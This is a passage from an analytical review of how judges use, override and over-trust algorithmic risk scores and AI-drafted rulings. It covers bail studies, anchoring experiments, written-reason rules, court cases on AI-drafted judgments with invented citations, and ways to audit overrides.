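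The trial covered 1,891 cases, but *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) states that only one judge took part, and Imai and colleagues mostly write of "the judge". The trial therefore provides a good deal of evidence about how that judge responded to the PSA but very little about how others would. If one judge in ten beats the tool, as in the mid-Atlantic city, the judge in this trial could happen to be one of them.

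Raji and Liu also object that a judge who sees a score in only half of the cases may decide to ignore it altogether, because people like to be consistent. For example, a judge who relies on scores only when more than 60 per cent of cases have one would ignore them throughout this trial, and the researchers would report no effect. The same judge would follow every score if the court printed one for each case. Ben-Michael and colleagues point to earlier checks that found no sign of one case influencing the next, but those checks would probably also miss a judge who ignored the scores from the first day.

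The published results are also interim, covering about 40 per cent of the trial's cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method, not as a conclusive evaluation of the PSA.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Decision | Tool | Outcome scored | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angelova and colleagues | Bail, mid-Atlantic city, 62 judges | Local points formula, seen by judges | Missed court or new arrest | 90% of judges worse than the tool |
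| Kleinberg and colleagues | Bail, New York City | Machine learning, not seen by judges | Mainly missed court | Tool could cut misconduct by up to 24.7% |
| Rambachan | Bail, New York City | Machine learning, not seen by judges | Mainly missed court | At least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes |
| Stevenson and Doleac | Sentencing, Virginia | State risk tool, seen by judges | Reoffending | Following the tool means less prison, slightly more reoffending |
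| Ben-Michael and colleagues | Cash bail, Dane County, one judge | PSA, seen in half of cases | Mainly new arrest | No gain from the tool, which was harsher than the judge |

The sharpest conflict is between the findings from the mid-Atlantic city, where the tool outperformed most judges, and those from Dane County, where it may have done worse than one judge. The results may differ partly because the two studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues used only the tool's ranking of defendants and took the release rate from the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the tool's actual recommendations, which also depend on where local officials set the cut-off for cash bail.

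A tool can rank defendants better than a judge does and still make worse recommendations. Suppose 25 of 100 defendants would be rearrested. The tool ranks all of them perfectly but recommends demanding bail from the riskiest 50, so it makes 25 errors, all of them needless demands. A judge demands bail from only 20 people, 12 of whom would have been rearrested. The judge makes 8 needless demands and misses 13 people who would have been rearrested, for a total of 21 errors, 4 fewer than the tool. But if the tool had picked the riskiest 20, it would have made only 5 errors. A judge in that position should keep the tool's ranking but reject its cut-off.

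The judges also had different information. In Dane County, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes described the defendant's job, family and ties to the area. Most of the mid-Atlantic judges heard less than this before deciding. It is reasonable to expect better overrides from judges who hold a fuller hearing, but no study has compared the two kinds of hearing with the same tool.

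Most of the tool's advantage came from applying a simple formula consistently, and more advanced software seems to account for less of it. When Angelova and colleagues replaced the city's points formula with a machine-learning model like Kleinberg's, misconduct fell by a further 0.4 points on average, and the share of judges who did worse than the tool rose from 90 to 95 per cent.

### What a prediction score leaves out

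All five studies measure whether a decision matched what people did or would have done, not whether it was just. The difference between the two is fairly small at bail hearings, because the law often limits the judge to considering the risk of misconduct. But a judge who accepts a higher risk because the defendant is a disabled parent's only carer still counts as a bad predictor in these data.

The outcomes these studies measure are also only rough proxies for the harms people care about. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* points out that Rambachan's study looks only at whether released people came to their next court date. Whether someone is rearrested depends partly on where police patrol. The Wisconsin analysis scores each decision by what the person would have done on a signature bond, so it counts cash bail as correct for someone who would have been rearrested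 either way, even though the bail did not prevent the rearrest.

There is no comparable study of judges who override a language model's draft. To run one, researchers would need another measure of a correct ruling, such as the verdict of several experienced judges who had read the whole file. That measure would be least reliable in hard cases, where such judges disagree.

The break-even rule still applies in those cases, but q means something different. For the defendant who broke curfew to drive a neighbour to hospital, q is the probability that punishing him would be wrong in law. Whether he or any number of similar defendants later attended court has no bearing on this probability. The judge can estimate it only by working through the arguments on each side, and should be less confident in the answer if other competent judges would decide the other way on the same facts.

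## Guarding against too much and too little trust in the machine

The break-even rule depends on q, the judge's estimate of the chance that a recommendation is wrong. But the recommendation can change that estimate before the judge has weighed any other evidence. Judges will set q too low if they trust the machine too much and too high if they trust it too little.

### How advice changes a decision

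Automation bias means following a machine's advice when other available information should have led to a different decision. It often develops after the advice has been good for a while. A clerk who has checked fifty drafts and found nothing wrong will probably read the fifty-first less carefully. At a bail hearing, a judge might learn that the defendant missed court because of a hospital stay and still follow the score. Perhaps more often, the judge never asks about the absence, because the score sheet seems to have covered it already. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point to research linking workload to how people react to automated advice, so a judge with sixty cases on the list is probably at more risk than one with six.

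Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to avoid it afterwards, even if they had also seen it outperform a person. Judges see a skewed sample of a risk tool's mistakes, because they may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime but never learn which detentions were needless. Judges who learn from this experience will come to distrust lenient recommendations most, although in the mid-Atlantic bail court, overriding those recommendations seemed to do the most harm.

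Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number seen first, doesn't require trusting the number. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before proposing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled high proposed about eight months on average, compared with about five for those who rolled low. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman's *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* cites a later experiment by Holger Spamann and colleagues in which an arbitrary number affected sentences at least as much as precedent affected rulings.

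A count of overrides can miss anchoring completely. Suppose a judge would have given three years, sees a recommendation of six, thinks it far too high and gives four. The court records an override, but the machine has added a year to the sentence. Researchers measure this influence as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final decision − first view| / |advice − first view|

Here the score is |4 − 3| / |6 − 3|, or one third. It would be 0 if the judge ignored the advice and 1 if the judge adopted it. A draft ruling can have a similar effect without any number, because a judge who rejects the draft's result may still answer only the questions it raised.

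### Experiments with a risk score

Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, tested how people use a risk prediction. They recruited 103 Americans online, most of whom had served on a jury, and gave them short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. They then saw a computer program's prediction and could change their answer. They knew the program was right for 68 per cent of defendants.

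Participants changed 390 of their 5,150 predictions (7.6 per cent), partly because they already agreed with the program 72 per cent of the time. But their accuracy rose only from 60.2 to 61.6 per cent, whereas copying the program would have raised it to 68 per cent. Judging by the reported figures, the program was right in about 64 per cent of the disagreements.

Participants were also poor at choosing which predictions to change. About 230 of the 390 changes corrected a mistake and about 160 introduced one, roughly the result of choosing at random. Participants saw only a few recorded facts about each defendant, so they had no private information to help them tell when the program was wrong. A judge who has heard from the defendant might do better.

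Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that lenient advice had the stronger effect, because participants switched to predicting no new crime 260 times and to predicting a new crime only 130 times. But participants had started out much harsher than the program, so they had far more lenient advice to disagree with. As a share of those disagreements, harsh advice did slightly more:

| Program's prediction | Disagreements before advice | Disagreements after advice | Fall |
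|---|---|---|---|
| No new crime | 1,149 | 939 | 18% |
| New crime | 309 | 229 | 26% |

Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran a similar experiment in 2019. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise it, people who saw a risk tool's advice predicted more accurately than those who did not, but much less accurately than the tool alone. The advice reduced false alarms for both Black and white defendants. Among high-risk defendants, however, its effect differed by race, so better average accuracy did not mean people used the advice even-handedly.

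These results look like algorithm aversion, but *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which laypeople followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Both findings make sense if people trust themselves most, an algorithm next and other people least.

Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, found much the same order among 1,019 Americans with experience in policing or law. Participants estimated a defendant's chance of committing another felony, then saw an estimate attributed to an algorithm, an experienced judge or a survey of people like themselves. This second estimate was the same whatever source was named. About 79 per cent of participants gave the advice less than half the weight in their final answer. But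 participants gave the algorithm 6 per cent more weight than the judge, and the judge about 12 per cent more than the survey.

Participants' comments about algorithms were a poor guide to their behaviour. One wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors" after changing their own predictions to match the algorithm's. A court that asks its judges whether they trust a tool may therefore learn little about how much the tool influences them. However, judges made up less than 3 per cent of the sample, too few for Kennedy and colleagues to analyse separately.

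### Judges who ignore scores or use them selectively

Interviews with judges provide better evidence about what happens in court. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) reports interviews with 23 people, including 15 judges, about a sentencing tool that Pennsylvania introduced in 2020. Judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool, calling it "useless", "boring" and "a waste of time".

Distrust of machines does not explain this well, because even strong supporters of risk tools disliked this one. After years of public opposition, the state's sentencing commission had removed the tool's most controversial parts. Judges saw only "Additional Information" for defendants at low or high risk, and "NA" for everyone else. "Additional Information" was meant to prompt the judge to order a background report, but it did not distinguish the safest defendants from the riskiest. Counties also had their own habits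 about ordering these reports, and judges were poorly informed about the tool. It is hard to call them irrational for ignoring advice with so little information. The judges interviewed may not be typical, since only 17 per cent of those Pruss approached took part, but the commission's own early analysis also found that the tool had no effect on sentences.

*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024), based on interviews with 27 judges from four large urban courts, found by contrast that these judges did use scores in bail hearings, but selectively, to justify stricter decisions. A judge might cite a high score when ordering a curfew but not mention a low score when the charge sounds alarming. The score may make a decision easier to defend without changing it.

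Selective use makes agreement figures hard to interpret. Esthappan cites a national survey in which 79 per cent of judges said they always or often made decisions consistent with the tool's recommendations. Some may have followed the tool, while others may have already held the same view and welcomed the support.

Some tools do change judges' decisions, rather than being ignored or used as cover. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study of more than 50,000 convictions in Virginia. Recommendations there made low-risk offenders 16 per cent more likely to avoid jail or prison for drug crimes, 11 per cent for fraud and 6 per cent for larceny. Kentucky's law also changed bail decisions. Across the research on risk tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find at most modest effects and no evidence that judges rely on the tools too much. They left out research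 on AI that drafts documents, where the danger of relying on it too much may be greater.

### Why a draft may get more trust than a score

In 2025, two American federal judges withdrew orders that contained AI errors, including the invented quotations that Ho and Martin describe. PYMNTS reports that both judges acknowledged that staff had used AI tools to help draft the orders. They explained in letters to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that the drafts had gone out before their chambers' usual review.

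The two orders are an uncertain example of automation bias. Somebody trusted the text enough to pass it on, but a judge may not have read the false passages and believed them. Two cases also can't show how often such errors happen, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted drafts judges have corrected or how many errors remain undiscovered. Still, the orders contrast sharply with the Pennsylvania case, where judges could hardly be persuaded to look at their tool.

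Effort is probably part of the explanation. A Pennsylvania judge who followed the tool had to order and read another report, whereas signing a draft finishes the case. Mistakes are also harder to see in a draft. A conflict between a low score and what the judge has just heard is obvious, but a false quotation may sit among forty accurate sentences. Careful prose in a clerk's memo usually reflects careful work, but a language model writes just as smoothly when it is wrong.

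A draft also gives the judge reasons, which are especially welcome when they support a decision the judge has already made. Nielsen and colleagues cite a study by John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li of a court in Shenzhen, China, where judges decided the outcome and then prompted a language model to justify it. Liu and Li warned that judges could easily overlook errors in arguments that always supported their decisions.

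*The art of judging in the era of AI* (Schwartz, 2026) describes recent experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School on how people reason with AI. People with access to AI did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after it had given them wrong advice. Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of AI output "cognitive surrender". If judges react the same way, their estimate of q will fall whether or not the draft is sound.

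Schwartz, a California judge, worries more about drafts that contain no errors. Suppose a party files a document late, and the court may excuse the delay, impose a fine or refuse the document. The judge reads a polished draft explaining why a fine is proportionate, agrees, and signs it without seriously considering whether to excuse the delay. Schwartz calls this "discretion flattening," meaning that a good analysis makes one permissible result look like the only one.

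A persuasive lawyer can have the same effect, as Schwartz concedes. She answers that people give more authority to machines, citing Logg and colleagues. But they studied laypeople's estimates and forecasts, which are very different from a judge's reading of a legal argument. A simpler difference is that an AI draft doesn't come with an opposing brief, as a lawyer's brief normally does.

The danger will be greater if judges turn to language models mainly in difficult cases, as Nielsen and colleagues suspect they will. They cite Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge who struggled for hours to decide whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Dictionaries didn't settle the question, so he consulted chatbots. He disclosed this in a separate opinion, and the answer would not have changed the result of the case.

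These explanations for why drafts get more trust than scores are all plausible but need a direct test. Researchers could give two groups of judges the same cases and recommendations, showing one group only a score and the other a reasoned draft. Half of the recommendations would be wrong.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents from around the world. These policies generally allow an algorithm to inform important decisions as long as a person oversees it. Green argues that most research shows people can't do this reliably. Policies that assume otherwise cause further harm, because they make flawed tools seem acceptable and shift the blame to whoever makes the final decision.

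Suppose a county buys a risk tool that exaggerates everyone's risk. When critics object, the county replies that judges make the final decision, and the supplier says the same when a judge follows the tool and jails someone needlessly. Having a judge involved has protected both from criticism, but nobody has fixed the tool.

Green would keep the judge and allow some algorithms. He proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. The public could then review this justification, and the agency would need approval before using the algorithm.

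People who are free to override a tool sometimes correct its errors and bias, but they can also add bias of their own. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County caught many of the scores that a software fault had made too low. Pruss cites a separate study which found that staff there reduced the racial gap the tool alone would have produced. In Virginia, judges' departures from the sentencing tool spared young offenders some of the longer sentences it would have led to, but departures also lengthened sentences for Black offenders.

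Another reply is that a judge is needed both to catch errors and to answer for the decision. That is a good argument for keeping the judge, but it doesn't justify using a bad tool.

Green's standard would also keep many tools out of court. The Dane County trial, for example, found no significant improvement in the judge's decisions. Green would presumably accept excluding them, but that would leave defendants with unaided judges, and the New York research found that many such judges make systematic mistakes about risk.

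Green is right that saying "a judge makes the final decision" does not answer a complaint about a tool's quality. But his claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too broad, because how well they can do so depends a good deal on whether they can see the original records, as the Allegheny staff could.

### Warnings

The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on written warnings when it allowed COMPAS scores at sentencing in *Loomis*. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested those warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, using fifty past cases with known outcomes. The warnings changed participants' estimates of risk and their confidence, according to a summary by Max Planck Law. They did not change bail decisions or make participants better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend.

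Putting the warnings in plain language made little difference, and neither did adding that the predictions were not very accurate. Strong graphical warnings did make participants follow the advice less when the researchers also gave them feedback and paid them for correct answers. Unfortunately, participants mostly rejected the advice when it was closer to the truth.

The experiment did not include judges, who might read a warning more carefully or might stop noticing it after many cases. A general warning such as "this score may be wrong" also gives a judge little to act on, because it applies equally to every defendant. A specific one, such as "this score counts a missed hearing on 3 March", gives the judge something to ask about.

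### A provisional view before the advice

A judge who writes down a provisional decision before seeing the AI's recommendation has a starting point that the machine did not supply. Like Madeira Dezem in Brazil, the federal judge Xavier Rodriguez sometimes has AI draft a ruling only after he has decided the case, in areas of law he knows particularly well, as Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reports.

In the study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, all participants made a prediction before seeing the program's. When the two differed, they usually kept their own, even though the program was usually right. No comparison group saw the advice first, so the study can't show how much of this reluctance came from predicting first. It does suggest that forming a provisional view may lead people to reject good advice as well as bad.

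Deciding first also doesn't protect a judge's reasons from the model's errors. The Shenzhen judges had decided before they used the model, which is why Liu and Li feared they would miss errors in its arguments. A judge should therefore note the main ground for the decision as well as the result. If the model's draft reaches the same result on a different ground, the judge can see the change and decide whether to accept it.

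Researchers have not yet tested whether this practice improves judges' rulings. It seems least worthwhile where the tool predicts well and the judge has only the same few recorded facts as the tool.

### The strongest contrary argument

Asking why a first number might be wrong can weaken anchoring. In 2000, Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer found that car experts valuing a used car were less influenced by a suggested price after listing reasons it might be wrong.

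A language model can supply the opposing case quickly. Lawfare describes an experiment in which a model answered questions put to the government in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, and suggests that judges could use models to prepare for oral argument. In the late-filing case, a judge could ask a model for the best argument for excusing the delay before accepting the fine proposed in the draft. That would address discretion flattening by showing the judge the option the draft left out.

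The model will produce a contrary argument even when there is no good one, so the fact that it produced one is no reason to override. Suttle and Lillis's contests also suggest that a stronger writer can win while arguing the weaker side. It is safer for the judge to ask for the best case for each result, at the same length and in separate conversations so that the first doesn't influence the second. The judge must then check both.

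A judge who already has a strong hunch can use a risk score as an argument against it. *The Intuitive-Override Model*, by DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues, suggests that judges use such tools to question their intuitions. For example, a judge about to jail somebody because of an alarming charge could treat a low score as a reason to stop and ask what other evidence of risk there is. DeMichele and colleagues interviewed judges about the PSA but did not test whether this habit improves their decisions. There is also no trial yet of judges who routinely ask a language model for the opposing argument.

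### Checking sources

Invented cases and quotations are the easiest errors to catch, as long as somebody checks every citation. If a draft has thirty citations and one is false, checking ten at random will find it only a third of the time. Opening the source is better than asking the model whether the citation is real, because the model may repeat the mistake.

A real case may not support the sentence that cites it, so the judge or clerk has to read the relevant passage. Even then, checking sources can't reveal a precedent that the draft left out, and it doesn't protect against discretion flattening.

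No one has yet tested how many errors judges catch when they check AI drafts under normal time pressure. A court could test this with few resources by planting known errors in practice drafts and timing the review. If a proper check takes almost as long as writing the ruling, the draft saves little time, and the court should use AI for something easier to verify.

### Interfaces that show alternatives

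An ordinary chatbot shows one answer at a time, although the model may answer differently if asked again. Nielsen and colleagues think this hides information a judge needs. Suppose a model classifies a trampoline as landscaping in six runs out of ten. A judge who asks once will probably see a confident "yes", while one who sees all ten answers side by side will realise that the question is close.

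They argue that such a display would have exposed a weakness in Newsom's trampoline experiment sooner. In a later case, Newsom did collect several answers from several models, and Nielsen and colleagues show how better software could have made that work faster and easier for others to check. They also recommend highlighting important passages in the original document instead of summarizing it. The highlighting might still miss the tenant's single remark about late payment, but the remark would remain on the page.

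Seeing several answers doesn't help when they all share the same mistake. Highlighting can also lead a hurried judge to skip everything that isn't highlighted.

The evidence for these interfaces comes from demonstrations and research with other users, not from trials with judges. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) found in an experiment with law students that AI could make legal work more efficient. A trial with judges would also need to measure whether they noticed more errors and considered more possible outcomes.

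### Training and feedback

Telling people when the machine was right may not be enough to change how much they rely on it. In a second experiment, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues told participants after every case whether the defendant had reoffended, which is far more feedback than any judge gets. This feedback had no noticeable effect on how much they used the advice. In a third experiment, paying participants for correct predictions had no noticeable effect either. Paying them to agree with the program did, but a court could not pay its judges to do that. Each version had only about 20 participants, so the experiments could have missed a moderate effect.

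Training has stronger support, because in the JudgeGPT trial it shifted working judges' use of AI towards tasks that are easier to check. But the trial did not measure whether trained judges were better at spotting a wrong answer. Researchers could test this by giving trained and untrained judges the same drafts. Some would be sound, and others would contain a false citation, omit a decisive fact or present one of several permissible outcomes as the only one. The sound drafts matter as much as the faulty ones, because they would show whether training also made judges more likely to reject good work.

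## Recording overrides and learning from them

A court can't give judges feedback on overrides that nobody recorded. Comparing a score sheet with the order shows that the judge departed from the recommendation, but not why. An edited draft may not even show that the judge departed from it.

### What to write down

A useful entry records the recommendation, the judge's decision, and the fact or value that led the judge to override it. It also records whether the fact was available to the system, because that determines what the court should fix. If the tool has no field for the fact, the supplier might add one. If the database is wrong, a clerk can correct it. If the fact was in a file that a language model had summarised, the court has evidence about how far to trust the summaries.

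An entry for a missing fact could be this short:

> The defendant's PSA score for missing court was 4, and the suggested condition was weekly reporting. The court released the defendant with text reminders only. The score counts a missed hearing on 3 March, but hospital discharge papers (exhibit 2) show that the defendant was in surgery that morning. The database has no field for the reason for an absence, so the tool could not take the surgery into account. The clerk is to mark the absence as excused and recalculate the score.

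An entry for a conflict of values needs a little more argument:

> The court finds no curfew violation, contrary to the AI draft of 6 May (attached, with model version). Both sides agree that the defendant drove a neighbour to the emergency room at midnight. The hospital record was in the file, so the system had the facts. The court reads the curfew as excusing medical emergencies because punishing them would not serve the curfew's purpose. The court would excuse anyone who did the same.

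The prosecutor can check the first entry and appeal if the discharge papers are false. The correction also helps the defendant, since the same absence would otherwise raise the score after any new arrest. The second entry gives an appeal court a clear legal question, whether curfew orders contain an exception for emergencies. If a dozen judges write the same exception, the court can add it to its standard order.

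Judges should also write a line when they follow a recommendation, such as "Followed; nobody raised a fact that the score leaves out." Otherwise the court can't detect the selective use of scores that Esthappan found. In a court that hears sixty cases a day, judges would have to use a tick box for most of them.

### Written reasons in New Jersey

In New Jersey, a judge who sets release conditions that depart from a risk assessment's recommendation must explain why in the release document (New Jersey Revised Statutes, *Notification to eligible defendant by court, conditions of release*, 2021).

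The state's appeal court applied this rule in *State of New Jersey v. C.W.* (2017). Prosecutors had charged a twenty-year-old man with attempting to sexually assault a child. His PSA scores were low (1 for missing court and 2 for new crime), but the pretrial service still recommended against release. The PSA excludes juvenile records, and his included an attempted sexual assault, two probation violations and an order for three years' confinement. The trial judge, apparently influenced by the low scores, released him on conditions and did not explain specifically why the recommendation was wrong. The appeal court told the judge to reconsider.

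The recommendation was no better explained than the ruling. Defence lawyers argued that certain charges triggered it automatically, and neither the prosecutor nor the deputy attorney general knew whether that was true. The prosecution also relied on an official classification of the man as highly likely to reoffend. An earlier appeal had sent part of that classification back for reconsideration, but neither side's lawyer told the trial judge. An entry should therefore include the source of each important fact and whether anyone disputes it.

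The appeal court listed other things the tool leaves out, including convictions in other states, the strength of the evidence, mental illness and drug dependence. Printing such a list on every score sheet would make it much easier for judges to say whether the tool could have taken a fact into account.

In *State v. Baker* (2017), the Supreme Court of New Jersey sent a case back for written reasons after a judge had released a defendant against the recommendation without giving any. The requirement to give written reasons is evidently enforced, but reasons written months later, when the judge knows which result they have to support, may not be the original ones.

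Requiring judges to explain only their departures also makes it easier to follow the recommendation. Crootof warned that judges who face more scrutiny for disagreeing with an algorithm will come to favour its advice. Albright gives the example of Milwaukee's district attorney, who faced calls for removal after a person released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics complained in part that the bail did not match the risk assessment. Asking judges for a brief reason whether they follow the recommendation or depart from it would reduce this pressure but not remove it.

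### Disclosure and appeal

In June 2025, a judge in Esquel, in Argentina's Chubut province, sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for robbery. The judgment contained a stray line, evidently from a chatbot, that presented section IV as ready to copy and paste. Section IV rejected the defence's objections to the camera footage and the expert report, which were central to the case.

In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel annulled a conviction. The trial judge had recorded neither his use of AI nor his instructions to it, so the appeal judges could not trace his reasoning, and they thought he had probably delegated the decision. The lead opinion conceded that nobody would have known he had used AI if not for a stray line in his ruling.

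In March 2026, Chubut's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia, reversed the annulment in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. It held that an appeal court reviews the reasons in the judgment, and that judges need not list the tools they used, just as they need not list the scholarship they consulted. Judges must follow the province's rules on AI, but a breach does not void a ruling unless it seriously affects a constitutional guarantee or causes a party concrete harm. A new panel would decide the defence's complaints about the evidence, which the annulment had left unanswered.

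The high court was right that a well-reasoned judgment should not be overturned because of one stray line. Its comparison with scholarship is weaker because a language model will write reasons for either result. Good reasons on the page are therefore poor evidence that the judge weighed the objections. A defendant who doesn't know that a chatbot wrote a passage also can't show that it did harm. But publishing every prompt would go too far, because a judge who asks for the best argument against her own view should not have to see her doubts raised in the next appeal. A court could instead disclose which parts AI drafted and keep the drafts in case an appeal court asks for them.

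Giammalva Bonfigli notes in *Copiar y pegar* that Colombia's Constitutional Court accepted judges' use of generative AI in 2024, under conditions. El Cronista reported a later Colombian case in which defence lawyers found a draft conviction with an 18-year sentence in the digital file before closing arguments. The draft showed signs of AI use and appeared to carry a signature. The trial court said that the upload was a mistake, but the Supreme Court moved the case to another judge. Judges who write down a provisional decision before consulting an AI system should therefore do so only after the evidence and arguments are complete, and should label the note as provisional.

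American appeal courts have mostly dealt with invented cases that reached the judge in an order drafted by a party's lawyer. In a Georgia divorce case reported by Akron Legal News (2025), the wife complained that the trial judge's order relied on two fictitious cases, and the appeal court vacated the order. *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman, 2026) reports that the same court met the problem again in June 2026 and called it "regrettable". In a California dispute over custody of a dog, described by the law firm AALRR, the losing side's own lawyer drafted the order that repeated the false citations. His client raised them only in a second attempt to revive an appeal that had lapsed.

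In *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map*, Mixon (2026), a managing attorney at the California Court of Appeal, argues that California should reverse any decision that rests on fabricated authority, even if the fabrication didn't change the result. Mixon thinks that nobody can review reasoning built on cases that don't exist. That is persuasive when the decision depended on the false case. But if a ruling cites nine real cases and one false one on a side issue, automatic reversal mainly punishes the winning party, who may have had nothing to do with the error. Chubut's test of concrete harm works better in that situation.

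Disclosure can also protect judges from suspicion. In February 2026, a federal appeal court noted that a trial judge had told the *Wall Street Journal* about using AI in a case on Texas election law. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI in Judicial Decisionmaking* (2026), the appeal judges were not certain whether it was the case they were reviewing, and a note in the file would have settled the question. But such notes depend on staff telling the judge when they use AI. According to heise online's *AI Garbage Exposed in US Judgments*, Julien Neals, one of the two federal judges who withdrew faulty orders in 2025, blamed an intern who had used ChatGPT without permission.

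### Judicial immunity

In the United States, a litigant who suspects that a judge let AI make the decision probably cannot sue the judge for damages. In *No Can Sue*, Yona describes how T. Matthew Phillips, a lawyer representing himself, sued the Nevada judge Mari Parlade over his divorce case. She had denied five of his motions because they lacked a required heading. Phillips said the heading was there but not in capital letters, and took this as proof that AI had rejected the motions without anyone reading them.

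A federal court dismissed the suit on 12 August 2026. Judges are immune even for mistaken or malicious decisions, unless the act was not judicial or the judge clearly lacked all jurisdiction. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made by AI*, sets out the court's four questions:

- Is the act a normal judicial function?
- Did the events happen in the judge's chambers?
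- Did the dispute centre on a case before the judge?
- Did it arise from dealing with the judge in an official capacity?

Ruling on motions in a pending case met this test, even on Phillips's allegation that AI alone had made the decision.

The court did not find that Parlade had used AI, and Berman saw nothing in the decision to support the claim. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* adds that the ruling leaves open whether such use would be lawful. Immunity blocks a claim for damages, but a litigant can still appeal or ask a higher court for a writ, an order to the judge. That makes the record more important. Phillips had to infer the use of AI from capital letters, and a clerk following a rigid checklist could have made the same mistake.

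### Auditing overrides

Suppose a judge overrode a risk tool 100 times last year, releasing 40 people against its advice and detaining 60. Only the releases can be checked, and 22 of those 40 people came back to court and stayed out of trouble. That is 55 per cent, but with so few cases the Wilson interval runs from about 40 to 69 per cent. If both kinds of error are equally bad, such releases are worthwhile when more than half turn out well. The interval includes 50 per cent, so the audit can't distinguish skill from chance. At a success rate of 55 per cent, the judge would need about 385 such releases to rule out 50 per cent, which would take nearly ten years at that rate of overrides.

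The choice of 50 per cent also matters. If a missed case of misconduct is three times as bad as a needless detention, at least 75 per cent of the releases must turn out well, and the whole interval is below that. A fair test of skill would compare the judge with colleagues who released people with similar scores. In the mid-Atlantic bail court, about 71 per cent of those released against advice stayed out of trouble, so 55 per cent would look low there.

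The calculation leaves out the other 60 overrides because a court can directly check only releases. If harsh overrides are less accurate, as they seemed to be in the mid-Atlantic court, an audit like this would cover only the more accurate part of a judge's record. It would also reward caution, since a judge could improve the figure by releasing only the safest people and jailing everyone else.

A court can still check the reasons for a detention. An auditor can find out whether the one-way ticket existed, or whether the score had already counted the stated reason. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025) compared New York City judges' decisions with the recommendations of an assessment that estimates how likely people are to return to court. From 2021 to 2023, the assessment recommended release without bail or conditions for 79 per cent of people charged with violent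 felonies, and judges granted it to 25 per cent. For misdemeanours the figures were much closer, at 92 and 78 per cent.

Some of the gap for violent felonies may reflect concern about danger rather than attendance. But the companion report, *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, found that judges were less likely to follow a release recommendation when a defendant had earlier warrants or convictions, or no stable home. The assessment already includes criminal history and living situation, so judges seem to have counted them twice. The report linked this double counting to judges' harsher treatment of Black defendants. An auditor could spot the problem from an override entry that gives only "prior record" as its reason, without knowing what the defendant would have done.

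### How much freedom to leave judges

| Policy | What an override requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Free override | Nothing, or a few words | Poor habits continue |
| Written reasons | An entry naming the fact or value | Judges may fall back on stock phrases |
| Second review | Another judge's agreement | Delay, perhaps with the defendant in jail |
| Limits for judges with poor records | Extra approval for some judges | Bad luck can look like bad judgment |
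| Near-binding recommendation | A listed exception or very strong evidence | The tool's errors become harder to correct |

A tool can fail to achieve its purpose if judges are free to override it. *Pretrial risk assessment instruments in practice* studied a large county in the southeastern United States and found little evidence that the county's tool shortened detention or increased release without money bail. Judges often chose something harsher than the tool recommended, particularly for Black and Latino defendants. Kentucky's judges could also override their tool with a few words, and the release rate there rose far less than the American Constitution Society calculated it would have if judges had always followed the recommendations.

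*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research institute RAND, examined the effects of greater compliance with a risk assessment tool. When the tool recommended release, 15 per cent of judges followed it less than 40 per cent of the time, and 22 per cent followed it more than 70 per cent of the time. Judges who departed from it often gave more weight than the tool did to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. A judge's age, area and earlier occupation helped predict compliance, but the characteristics the researchers observed left half of the variation between judges unexplained.

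Judges who often followed the tool released more than three times as many defendants as those who seldom did, but recidivism rates did not differ between the defendants assigned to each group. The comparison covers everyone assigned to a judge, including people who stayed in jail, so a strict judge can't appear more successful just by releasing a few safe people. Anwar and colleagues conclude that if the less compliant judges followed the tool more often, courts could release more people and reduce racial disparities without affecting public safety.

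This is a good argument for making it harder to detain someone against a recommendation to release, but not for binding judges to recommendations to detain, which the simulation did not cover. The prediction also depends on reluctant judges behaving like willing ones. A judge ordered to release more people might add a strict curfew to every release, and a defendant who breaks it could end up in jail anyway.

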